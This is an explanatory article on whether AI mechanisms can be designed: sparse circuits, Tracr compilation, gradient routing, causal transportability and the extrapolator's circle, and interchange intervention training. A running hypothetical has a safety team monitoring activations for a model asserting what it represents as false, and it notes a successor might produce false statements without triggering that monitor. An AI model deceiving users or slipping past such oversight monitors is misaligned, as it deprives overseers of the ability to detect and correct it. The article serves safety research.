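# Can AI mechanisms be designed? Interpretable architectures, direct engineering of learned mechanisms, and whether findings carry over to future systems

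## Designed training and undesigned mechanisms

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Programmers write a procedure to set the weights rather than choosing them directly. The procedure starts with random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, until the network does its task well. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have billions of weights. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a research post by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

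The training recipe consists of the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the data, the objective (how the procedure scores errors), the optimiser (how it updates the weights), the scale and the random seed. A mechanism is the set of interacting parts inside the trained network that produces a given behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares developers to gardeners. A gardener's choice of species, water, light and trellis determines roughly where the plant grows, but nobody can predict its exact shape.

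The training recipe doesn't specify the mechanism because the objective normally scores only the network's outputs. For most tasks, many different sets of weights give good outputs on the training data, and any of them will do. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) criticizes standard training for being based on inputs and outputs, without regard to the mechanisms between them.

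Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer a model's mechanisms after training. Other researchers try to determine some of those mechanisms in advance, or to change them deliberately once they exist. Design control is the degree to which a designer's choice, rather than chance in training, determines a mechanism. It matters for safety because researchers can only study existing systems, while much of the worry concerns systems that no one has built yet.

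### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are variants of one architecture, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the layers as adding to a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the stream holds the original token vector plus everything the layers have added, and a final step converts that total into a score for every possible next token. Early layers pass results to later ones through the stream, which does no computing itself.

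The layers alternate between two kinds, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 of each. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At position i, a head assigns each position j up to i a share A(i,j), with the shares adding up to one. It then adds to the stream the sum over j of A(i,j) · W · x(j), where x(j) is the vector at position j and W is a matrix of learned weights. The shares determine how much the head draws on each position, using W to extract the information. An MLP layer handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function to it and adds the result to the stream.

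Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, such as the output of one neuron at one token, so they change with the input. A designer can intervene on either the weights or the activations.

A training recipe can make a mechanism possible without specifying it. In small attention-only transformers, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads appeared only in models with at least two layers. The researchers chose the number of layers, but the heads themselves developed in training. The most arbitrary part of the recipe is the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but whether they also end with different mechanisms has to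 be tested.

### Circuits, and how to test a claim about one

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers identify as carrying out one task. The idea comes from work on vision networks, where *Zoom In* (2020) proposed that studying the connections between neurons could reveal meaningful algorithms in the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, defines the term precisely. Its nodes are individual neurons, single channels of an attention head, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight that joins two nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that circuits can overlap, since one weight can take part in many of them and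 contribute differently to each.

The leading hypothesis for why circuits are hard to find in ordinary networks is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. This is possible because a space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at exact right angles but many more at nearly right angles, and the overlaps do little harm if few concepts are active at once. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized commercial model, and he suspects that even a small model may hold a billion.

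In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) produced superposition in a network whose contents they already knew. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. The researchers then trained a compression of that stream to as few as 6 dimensions with no real loss in performance. In an 8-dimensional version, the quantities essential to the task mostly kept their own directions, irrelevant tokens dropped out, and the variables that record position shared overlapping directions.

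Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero or an average and seeing what the network can no longer do. Gao and colleagues used the average over the training data. They ablated everything outside the circuit to check that the circuit is sufficient for the task, then ablated only the circuit to check that it is necessary.

Passing such tests does not establish faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit describes what the full model does rather than merely giving the same answers. Gao and colleagues concede that ablating to the average is an imperfect measure of it. A second Tracr program illustrates the difference. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled network that sorts numbers, penalising any departure from the original's output at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity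 between its layer outputs and the original's, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged only about 0.8. The original recorded each number's destination by switching on one slot out of several, while the compressed network appeared to encode the destination as the size of a single number. The source code would therefore have predicted nearly every answer correctly but misdescribed how the compressed network reached it.

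### Three meanings of "sparse"

Much of the work on designed mechanisms relies on sparsity, a term with at least three uses. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so those connections do not exist. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep roughly one weight in 1,000. In an activation-sparse network, most neurons are inactive on a given input, though each may be connected to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models are also mildly activation-sparse, with about one activation in four nonzero. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token to a few of them. It is sparse because most experts are unused for any given token, but nearly every weight inside each expert is nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class such networks as weight-dense. Evidence that weight sparsity makes circuits readable is therefore, on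 its own, weak evidence that circuits in a mixture of experts are readable.

### Form, place and content

A designer could try to control the mechanism's form (how many connections there are and whether the parts fall into separate modules), its location (which part of the network does the job), or its content (which algorithm the network uses).

Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections in their models by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. The models learned to predict Python code, in which a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention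 head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the point where the string must end. The researchers had not specified this mechanism, and they spent about a day's work on each circuit they interpreted to find out how it worked.

Gradient routing, a method from Cloud and colleagues, lets designers choose where in a network something is learned. It blocks some of the weight updates during training, so that each example changes only the region assigned to it. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The code had 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of it and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that discouraged large values in the code. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to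 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur each time. The results varied negligibly over 20 runs. The training method imposed this separation, since an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of the two sets of digits can encode the other fairly well too. The researchers chose which half of the code would represent each digit, but optimisation determined how the 16 numbers in that half represented it.

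Tracr compiles an algorithm written by a programmer into a model's weights, without any training. In the compiled program that computes the fraction of x's so far, one MLP layer marks each token as an x or not, and one attention head averages those marks. After the sequence x, a, c, x, the answer is one half.

These are working distinctions, and real methods can fall under more than one. Tracr determines form, place and content. Gradient routing determines what kind of information a region holds, so it partly determines content. Choosing a model's depth is a choice about form, but it can also rule out an algorithm, as when a transformer with a single attention layer did not develop induction heads.

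### A finding about this year's model

Suppose a safety team discovers that whenever its company's current model asserts something that it internally represents as false, the activations in one layer shift in a particular direction. The team builds a monitor that raises an alarm when it detects this shift. A year later, the company trains a successor on more data, with a modified architecture and a different seed. Behavioural tests can compare the two models' answers, but they cannot establish that the direction still exists in the successor, that it still means the same thing, or that false statements do not now arise in some other way. Developers already monitor the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and this technique faces a similar doubt. OpenAI calls it informative at present but warns that it may break down over time.

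The team can repeat its discovery from scratch in every new model if it has time and the methods still work. Otherwise, to have reason to expect the old finding to hold, it needs to know what the old and new models share and whether the monitor depends only on that. The formal theory of such conditions is called transportability. Design control is attractive because it might supply the shared part. Gao and colleagues hope for something weaker, that transformers learn "universal circuit motifs" which recur across scales in both sparse and dense models. They call this plausible, but their evidence is preliminary.

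Suppose the company controls form and makes both models equally sparse. Circuits should be easier to find in each, but limiting connections doesn't force the two models to learn the same circuit. The best-known evidence comes from very small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained such networks on sums modulo 59. Typically the network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. In the paper's Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles and scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)). This requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points and works from the midpoint, which needs only an absolute value. The midpoint is closer to the centre of the circle the further apart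 the two points are, so the score is also multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

That factor can be used to tell the two algorithms apart, because only a Pizza network's confidence should depend on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in a network with its attention held constant, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary attention looked like a Clock. They also reported that small changes in settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned from the same training data.

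This interpretation is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed networks published by Zhong and colleagues, treating all the neurons that share a frequency as one object. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to each group of neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise in practice. In their experiments, the shape did depend on a different design choice, which was how the network received its two numbers. When the numbers were supplied side by side instead of added together, the disc became a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions to describe.

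*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that networks share one abstract algorithm, but it reports differences in the details. Simple one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers to add, and one-layer transformers used far fewer. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how closely one compares them. The safety team's monitor reads particular activations, so a match only at the abstract level would not keep it working.

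*Seeing is Believing* (2023) comes closer to directly testing control over form, because its training method pushes a network towards visibly separate modules. The researchers again used modular addition, and added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the trained network was quite different from the second layer to the output. New seeds produced varied layouts that shared some features. They usually had an odd number of modules, which fits a mechanism of majority voting, and there were many copies of a pattern in which three neurons feed one. This is only a handful of runs on a toy problem. Still, a monitor that relied on the voting might have been usable on most of those networks, while one that relied on a particular connection near the output might have needed rebuilding after a tiny change to the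 starting weights.

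## What must be shared for a finding to carry over

Other sciences regularly face the safety team's problem. For example, a trial shows that a drug works in one group of patients, and a hospital wants to know whether it will work in another. The system researchers studied is the source, and the system they want to apply the finding to is the target. Most of the literature on this problem lists threats, or ways a result might fail to carry over. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out the theory of transportability, in which they instead look for assumptions that, if true, would justify applying the result.

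### Selection diagrams

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a function that determines its value from the variables pointing at it and from unmeasured influences. The notation do(x) means that researchers set the variable X to the value x, overriding whatever would normally determine it. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y in the source under this intervention, and P*(y | do(x)) is the corresponding probability in the target.

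Pearl and Bareinboim represent differences between source and target by adding nodes labelled S to a causal diagram, which is then called a selection diagram. An S node points at a variable if the function that determines it, or the distribution of its unmeasured influences, might differ between the two. Leaving out an S node is a substantive assumption that the variable works the same way in both places. If S nodes pointed at every variable, the experiment would have no bearing on the target.

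In their first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older, so the overall effect there may differ. If age is the only variable with an S node, the transport formula is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

For each age group z, one multiplies the result from Los Angeles by P*(z), the share of New Yorkers in that group, and adds up the products. Only the Los Angeles result requires an experiment, since P*(z) can be found by ordinary observation of the target, such as a census.

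The formula has two conditions. Among people of the same age who get the same treatment, knowing a person's city must give no further information about the outcome. The treatment must also leave z unchanged, which is safe to assume when z is age. Some differences between the cities don't matter. New Yorkers might be more eager to seek the treatment, for example, but the trial assigned it at random, so its estimate doesn't depend on who would have chosen it.

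### Mechanism type as z

The same formula applies to AI models if z is the mechanism that a model uses. Suppose an intervention to suppress a harmful behaviour succeeds 90% of the time in models that use mechanism A and 20% of the time in models that use mechanism B. If 80% of the models studied use A and the rest use B, the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If only 30% of future models use A, the rate falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%, although the intervention works as well as before on each mechanism. If a design guarantees that every future model uses A, the rate is 90%.

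More generally, when a share p of the target models uses A, the success rate is 0.2 + 0.7p. The 0.7 is the difference between the success rates on A and B, so a guarantee would add little if the intervention worked nearly as well on B. A company with a single successor model has another reason to want a guarantee, because its success rate will be either 90% or 20%, depending on whether the model uses A or B. The 41% only expresses the company's uncertainty about which rate applies.

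Researchers could estimate p for existing models by taking apart a sample of them, but they can't do this for models that don't exist yet. Pearl and Bareinboim's formal definition of transportability also assumes that researchers can observe the target. It counts a causal effect as transportable if they can compute it uniquely from those observations together with experiments and observations in the source. A design guarantee would replace the missing observations by setting the share of A to one.

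The example also has no S node pointing directly at success, so it assumes that the 90% rate for mechanism A still holds in a larger model trained on different data. A guarantee about which mechanism a model has does not establish that assumption.

### Labels that stand in for a mechanism

Identifying a mechanism takes work, so developers may prefer to sort models by something easier to measure, such as a behavioural test that models with mechanism A tend to pass. This can go wrong, as the second example from Pearl and Bareinboim shows. Suppose nobody recorded age in either city, and researchers group people by language proficiency instead. Proficiency is related to age but has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier, a New Yorker at a given level will tend to be younger than someone at the same level in Los Angeles. Age determines how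 people respond to the treatment, so its effect at that level differs between the cities.

The same could happen with the behavioural test. Suppose that 95% of the studied models that pass it use mechanism A. The intervention then succeeds in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5% of the passing models. If only half of the passing models in the next generation use A, the success rate falls to 55%. More data on test scores from the studied models would not have revealed the problem. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the same data can fit a diagram in which z matters directly and one in which it is only a stand-in. The two diagrams may call for different formulas, and choosing between them takes causal knowledge.

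### When the intervention changes the mechanism

The simple transport formula fails if the intervention is further training that changes the mechanism. Suppose the training turns half of the A models into B models and leaves the B models unchanged. It succeeds for 90% of the models that end up with A and 20% of those that end up with B. If 30% of the target models start with A, a developer who uses that share would predict a success rate of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. But only 15% of the models still use A after the training, so the actual rate is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 30.5%. A design that guaranteed A before the further training would give 55% rather than 90%, because half of the models would switch to B.

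The correct weighting, from Pearl and Bareinboim, is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x))

The weights now describe the target after the intervention. One example is a drug that affects a disease partly through a biological marker, such as cholesterol. If people in the target differ from those originally studied only in how the marker responds to the drug, researchers can estimate the new weights by observing people in the target who already take it. This method also requires that the target already exist and that no hidden factor influence both the marker and the decision to take the drug.

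One fix is to define z as the mechanism a model had before the further training. The success rate is 55% for models that start with A and 20% for models that start with B. Weighting these rates by the starting shares of 30% and 70% gives the right answer, 30.5%, but only if the training converts A into B at the same rate in the target as in the source. A developer who controls the initial mechanism but changes the later stages of training cannot be sure of that.

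### Knowing how causes combine

A selection diagram records which variables affect which but allows them to interact in any way, so Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis. They note that further assumptions, for instance that the effects of different causes simply add up, would justify carrying over more findings.

Cinelli and Pearl develop this idea in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (2021), using Russian roulette as one example. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills a player with probability 1/6 in any city, whatever else might have killed that person. Suppose 4% of the people in one city would die over some period anyway. If everyone there plays once, 1 − 0.96 × 5/6 = 20% die. In a city where 10% would die anyway, 1 − 0.90 × 5/6 = 25% die. Adding the first city's increase of 16 percentage points would have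 predicted 26%, and applying its fivefold ratio would have predicted 50%. Knowing how the revolver works is enough to predict the correct figure. The causal diagram alone does not justify a prediction, because other causes of death differ between the cities and an S node therefore points at the outcome.

A designed safeguard could support similar reasoning. If a filter caught nine in ten harmful outputs whichever model produced them, a developer could predict that it would cut one model's rate of harmful outputs from 10% to 1% and another's from 30% to 3%. This prediction depends on the filter working equally well on both models' outputs, but a more capable model might produce harmful outputs that the filter misses more often.

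### The extrapolator's circle

On the usual account, as Reiss (2017) describes it, a researcher first draws a conclusion about the system under study, the source, and then makes a second inference to another system, the target. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) discusses a problem that can make the first step pointless, the extrapolator's circle, which LaFollette and Shanks had raised in 1996. Suppose that X causes Y in the source by way of Z. To show that X also causes Y in the target, a researcher might check that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. But those two checks would answer the question without any evidence from the source.

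*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, says that a good method of extrapolation must work even when the two systems differ in ways that matter, and with only limited information about the target. The safety team faces the extrapolator's circle if it must fully analyse each new model to find out whether its old finding still applies, because after a full analysis it no longer needs the old finding. The team needs a way to compare the two models that takes less work. Trott discusses Steel's approach to the problem in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, and has also proposed axes of correspondence for comparing mechanisms across language models.

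Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ, preferably at a late bottleneck through which any effect must pass. If a change at the start of the process also reaches the bottleneck in the target, upstream differences were not enough to block it, and researchers don't need to examine them.

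His main case is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in various animals. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Rats and mice differed sharply in how susceptible they were, so researchers needed to know which was the better guide to humans. All three species convert the poison into the same intermediate product, mice at a higher rate. At the next stage, mice detoxify that product extremely well, while rats and humans do not. In rats it also binds to DNA in the liver. On this evidence, rats are the better model. Comparing only the first stage could have suggested that mice were in more danger than rats.

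Researchers could do some of this work on human cells, without giving anyone the poison, but they still needed to know something about human metabolism. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* argues that Steel's method does not escape the circle, because it depends on prior judgements about where species are likely to differ. Steel bases these judgements on known similarities among related organisms.

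Wilde and Parkkinen are more optimistic. They use robustness analysis, which looks for agreement across different models, to argue that the International Agency for Research on Cancer makes reliable extrapolations from mechanisms. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which includes case studies from the development of statins, concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly a method establishes that the mechanisms are similar. That makes the circle partly a matter of degree. More direct evidence takes more work to gather, and at some point gathering it becomes a full study of the target.

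Even when comparative process tracing works, it supports only the claim that a cause matters in the target, not a figure such as 90%.

### Predicting an effect that nobody has observed

Khosrowi (2019) objects in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten the poison, and some had already developed cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually need predictive extrapolation, in which neither the intervention nor its effect has yet occurred in the target.

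He gives the example of free bed nets treated with insecticide. They reduce malaria in one population because people install them properly, but people in another might use them as fishing nets. If nobody has ever distributed nets in the second population, its statistics can't show how people there would use them. Researchers could find out by distributing some nets as a test, but then they would be measuring the effect in the target directly, which is the circle again.

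Populations can also differ in ways that the simple transport formula does not allow for. Khosrowi considers an outcome Y that depends on a treatment X and on another variable W, such as teacher quality. In his simplified model, raising X by one unit changes Y by b + gW. A researcher can measure W in the target population and adjust for it, but the adjustment is correct only if b and g are the same there as in the study population. X may not even affect Y in the target. In the two-mechanism example, adjusting for the share of models that use A would not help if A responded differently to the intervention in larger models, or if future models used neither A nor B.

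Khosrowi sees some hope for predictive extrapolation. Researchers could test parts of the process separately, for instance by checking whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes from the target area. They could also ask residents what they would do with the nets. People may misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, but their answers give some information about the target before the intervention.

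A future AI model is a harder target than a town without bed nets because it doesn't exist yet and can't be studied. But developers do have a plan for building it. If that plan determines the relevant mechanism, design could avoid the circle, because developers would have information about the target in advance, without first measuring the intervention's effect in the finished model.

### Effects relative to a training recipe

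AI researchers have begun to use this vocabulary. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat a change to training as a treatment and define its effect relative to a particular training recipe ψ:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here a is the treatment, such as adding mathematical data, and y is an outcome, such as a score on a reasoning test. The symbol ∅ means leaving the recipe unchanged. The effect τ is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Under this definition, the claim that mathematical data improves reasoning is incomplete without a specified recipe.

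Full-scale experiments are usually too expensive, so researchers run them on a cheaper proxy recipe ψ′, often for a smaller model. The proxy is valid for a given treatment and outcome exactly when the effect is the same under both recipes, that is, when τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). In the two-mechanism example, suppose the harmful behaviour never stops without the intervention, and treat the intervention as part of training. The effect is 0.76 under a recipe that produces mechanism A 80% of the time and 0.41 under one that produces it 30% of the time. Neither recipe is a valid proxy for the other, even though the intervention's effect on a given mechanism is the same under both. A proxy can also be valid when the mechanisms differ, if the intervention has the same effect on each of them. A shared mechanism is one reason to expect a finding to carry over, but it is not necessary.

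Researchers often pool results from many recipes to get a larger sample. König and colleagues note that the average is valid for a particular recipe only if it equals that recipe's own effect. The seed is part of the recipe, so an average over many seeds may be wrong for the seed a company uses in its expensive final run.

Proxies sometimes predict very well. König and colleagues cite researchers at DeepSeek who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several studies found that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, hold only while the composition of that data stays the same. Small models also can't be used to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. The best-established predictions are of a model's average error in predicting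 text, and they are not evidence that its mechanisms are equally predictable.

Experiments on proxies can't by themselves show that the proxies are valid across scales. That requires further experiments at a larger scale, so the extrapolator's circle arises here too. König and colleagues see some ways around this. A field can learn over time which kinds of result tend to hold at larger scales, and theory may support an extrapolation before anyone has tested it.

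They consider it a separate problem when researchers test a cheaper treatment in place of the one they want to learn about. Privacy researchers, for instance, often fine-tune a finished model on some documents for several passes to estimate how much a model would leak about documents that appeared once in its original training. This tends to overestimate leakage, because repeated passes increase memorisation, while memorisation of documents from early in a single pass tends to fade. By the same reasoning, adding a mechanism to a finished model is a different treatment from building it in at the start of training, and success with one is not direct evidence about the other.

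### Claims about mechanisms as causal claims

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply causal inference to interpretability research. They sort claims using Pearl's hierarchy, which distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their running example is a model that refuses dangerous requests. If researchers can decode refusal from a layer's activations, the two are associated. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations have a causal influence on refusal for the prompts tested. Saying that a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is a stronger, counterfactual claim. None of this evidence shows that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to evade the model's safeguards.

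A network may not use all the information that can be decoded from it. Joshi and colleagues describe work on BERT, an older language model, in which a simple classifier could read words' parts of speech from the model's activations with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such classifiers exploit, the model's ability to predict words barely changed. The safety team's monitor could have the same weakness. The direction it reads might accompany false statements in the current model without helping to produce them. A successor could then produce false statements by the same mechanism but without that signal.

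In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They call these gaps between claim and evidence potential ones because a word such as "encodes" may be only a convention of the field, so the result is better evidence of loose language than of false findings.

They also apply the idea of transportability. Suppose that adding a certain vector to GPT-4's activations makes it more honest on one set of prompts. Whether this also works on other prompts, or in other models, is a question about transport, and they observe that interpretability researchers have mostly not adopted the available tools for answering it. They regard failures of model editing as the predictable result of assuming transport without examining it, and note that steering vectors can also fail outside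 the conditions in which researchers tuned them. They leave open whether the formal criteria could predict, before an edit, where it will hold.

### Four conditions for relying on a design

A design could replace observation of a target that does not yet exist under four conditions. The target must use the design, the design must fix the mechanism on which the finding depends, the account of that mechanism must be correct, and the rest of the network must not bypass that mechanism. These conditions are a reasonable inference from this work, which does not prove them.

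Whether the target uses the design is mostly its developers' decision, and outsiders could in principle check it before training begins. But any forecast about future models in general still depends on how many of them use the design. Suppose half use a design that guarantees mechanism A, and the other half use A only 30% of the time. If the success rate is 90% in the first half and 41% in the second, the overall rate is 65.5%.

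The design has to fix the features relevant to the finding across random seeds, data and scale, and through any later training. How much it has to fix depends on the finding. A design that produces A in 95% of runs gives a success rate of 86.5%, which may be good enough for many purposes. But a developer who infers the 95% from small models is extrapolating how often the design itself will produce A in larger ones.

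The account of the mechanism can be wrong even when it predicts the right answers, as with the compressed sorting network that Lindner and colleagues trained. If researchers have labeled two different mechanisms "A", the label is like language proficiency in the New York example. The 90% success rate would depend on the proportions of the two mechanisms in the models studied, and a design that reliably produced "A" could still change those proportions.

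A model can bypass a designed mechanism even if the mechanism works as intended and the account of it is accurate. Joshi and colleagues discuss activation patching, in which researchers replace the activity of some components with activity from another run of the model. If the model's behaviour changes, those components are sufficient to change it, but other pathways may be sufficient too. In a selection diagram, a new pathway in the target appears as an S node pointing at the outcome. Suppose a larger network produces the harmful behaviour by another pathway in a quarter of cases, and the intervention has no effect on that pathway. The success rate falls from 90% to 67.5%, although the designed mechanism works as before. The absence of a bypass is probably the hardest condition to check, because it concerns everything outside the designed part, and a larger network has more room for other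 pathways.

If each of the four conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Evidence for these conditions can come from different sources. Repeated training runs can show how reliably a recipe has produced a mechanism so far, but the next, larger run may differ. A compiler such as Tracr gives a stronger reason to expect a particular mechanism, because it does not rely on a sample of past training runs.

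## Networks whose mechanism is specified in advance

A designer can choose a network's mechanism in advance by writing its weights directly instead of training it. This requires a way to express an algorithm in steps that a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a programming language for this, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

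### A programming language for transformers

A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length. Elementwise operations, such as adding one to every number, work on each entry separately and correspond to MLP layers. Two other operations, select and aggregate, together move information between positions and correspond to an attention head. Select checks every pair of positions against a condition, such as "the two tokens are the same". Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. If a position selects the first two entries of 10, 20, 30, it receives 15. Another operation, selector_width, counts how many positions each position selected. For the letters of "hello" and the same-token condition, it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, because only the l occurs twice.

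The language leaves out anything a transformer could not run. It has no loops that repeat a variable number of times, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. An author can therefore work out from a program how many layers and heads are enough for the task. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program for a counting task and trained a transformer of the size it required, scoring the transformer's answers and attention patterns during training. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns closely resembled those of the program.

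### Sorting numbers, from code to weights

Tracr, the compiler from Lindner and colleagues, dispenses with the training. One of their example programs sorts a list of numbers that contains no repeats. With its variables renamed, the program is:

```
not_larger  = select(tokens, tokens, <=)
destination = selector_width(not_larger)
move        = select(destination, indices, ==)
output      = aggregate(move, tokens)
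```

In the first line, each token selects every token no larger than itself. The second line counts the selected tokens, which gives each token's place in the sorted list. In the third line, each position selects the token that belongs there, and the fourth line fetches that token.

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out every value each operation could produce, which is possible because the user declares a limited vocabulary and a maximum input length. It then converts each operation into an attention or MLP block, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream so that the variables don't interfere. Finally, it writes the blocks out as weight matrices.

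For the list 30, 10, 20, a start marker occupies position 0 and the numbers occupy positions 1 to 3. The first attention head carries out the first line of the program. Attention computes averages and cannot count directly, so each token also attends to the start marker. A token that selects k numbers spreads its attention evenly over k + 1 positions, so the marker's share is 1/(k + 1). The first MLP layer converts that share back into k.

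| Token | Numbers it selects | Marker's share | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30, 10, 20 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10, 20 | 1/3 | 2 |

The second attention head matches destinations to positions, so position 1 receives 10, position 2 receives 20 and position 3 receives 30. The second MLP layer does nothing and exists only because attention and MLP layers alternate. The heads in this program must be able to attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, since the smallest number may come last.

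Anyone who compiles this program again gets the same mechanism, including any mistakes in the program. For example, given 20, 10, 20, the program counts three numbers for each 20, so it sends both to position 3 and leaves position 2 empty. Lindner and colleagues break such ties by adding to each number a small multiple of its position. The compiled network is also built only for lists up to a declared maximum length and for tokens declared in advance. For functions of continuous numbers, Tracr produces an approximation made of straight-line pieces.

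### Training towards a causal model

Compiled networks look little like trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, keep ordinary training but specify the algorithm that the network should end up with. Their method, interchange intervention training, has four steps:

1. Write a causal model of the task, which is a small program with named intermediate variables.
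2. Assign each variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the causal model on the base, but give one variable the value it would have had on the source. Make the same swap in the network, using the activations of the part assigned to that variable.
4. Treat the causal model's output as the correct answer and adjust the network's weights towards it. Repeat with other pairs of inputs and other variables.

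For a variable V assigned to the network part Π, training minimises the sum, over base inputs b and source inputs s, of:

Loss( C(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; Π ← Π(s)) )

C is the causal model, N is the network, and the arrow means "set to the value from the source". If this sum is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model correctly predicts what the network will do under every such swap.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that must output true only when both its inputs, a and b, are true. The causal model has one variable for each input, and the network has one hidden unit for each variable. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first unit computes 0.45a + 0.05b and the second computes 0.05a + 0.5b. The network outputs true if the sum of the two units exceeds 1. This is correct for all four combinations of inputs, since the sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most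 0.55 otherwise.

If researchers copy the first unit's value from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true), both variables in the causal model become true, so its answer is true. The network's total is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so its answer is false. Of the 32 possible swaps across the two units, the network gets 6 wrong, an accuracy of 81.25%. One training update raised this to 100%, but the first unit still gave b a weight of 0.05. Perfect accuracy shows that the network follows the causal model under these swaps, but not that each part holds only its assigned variable.

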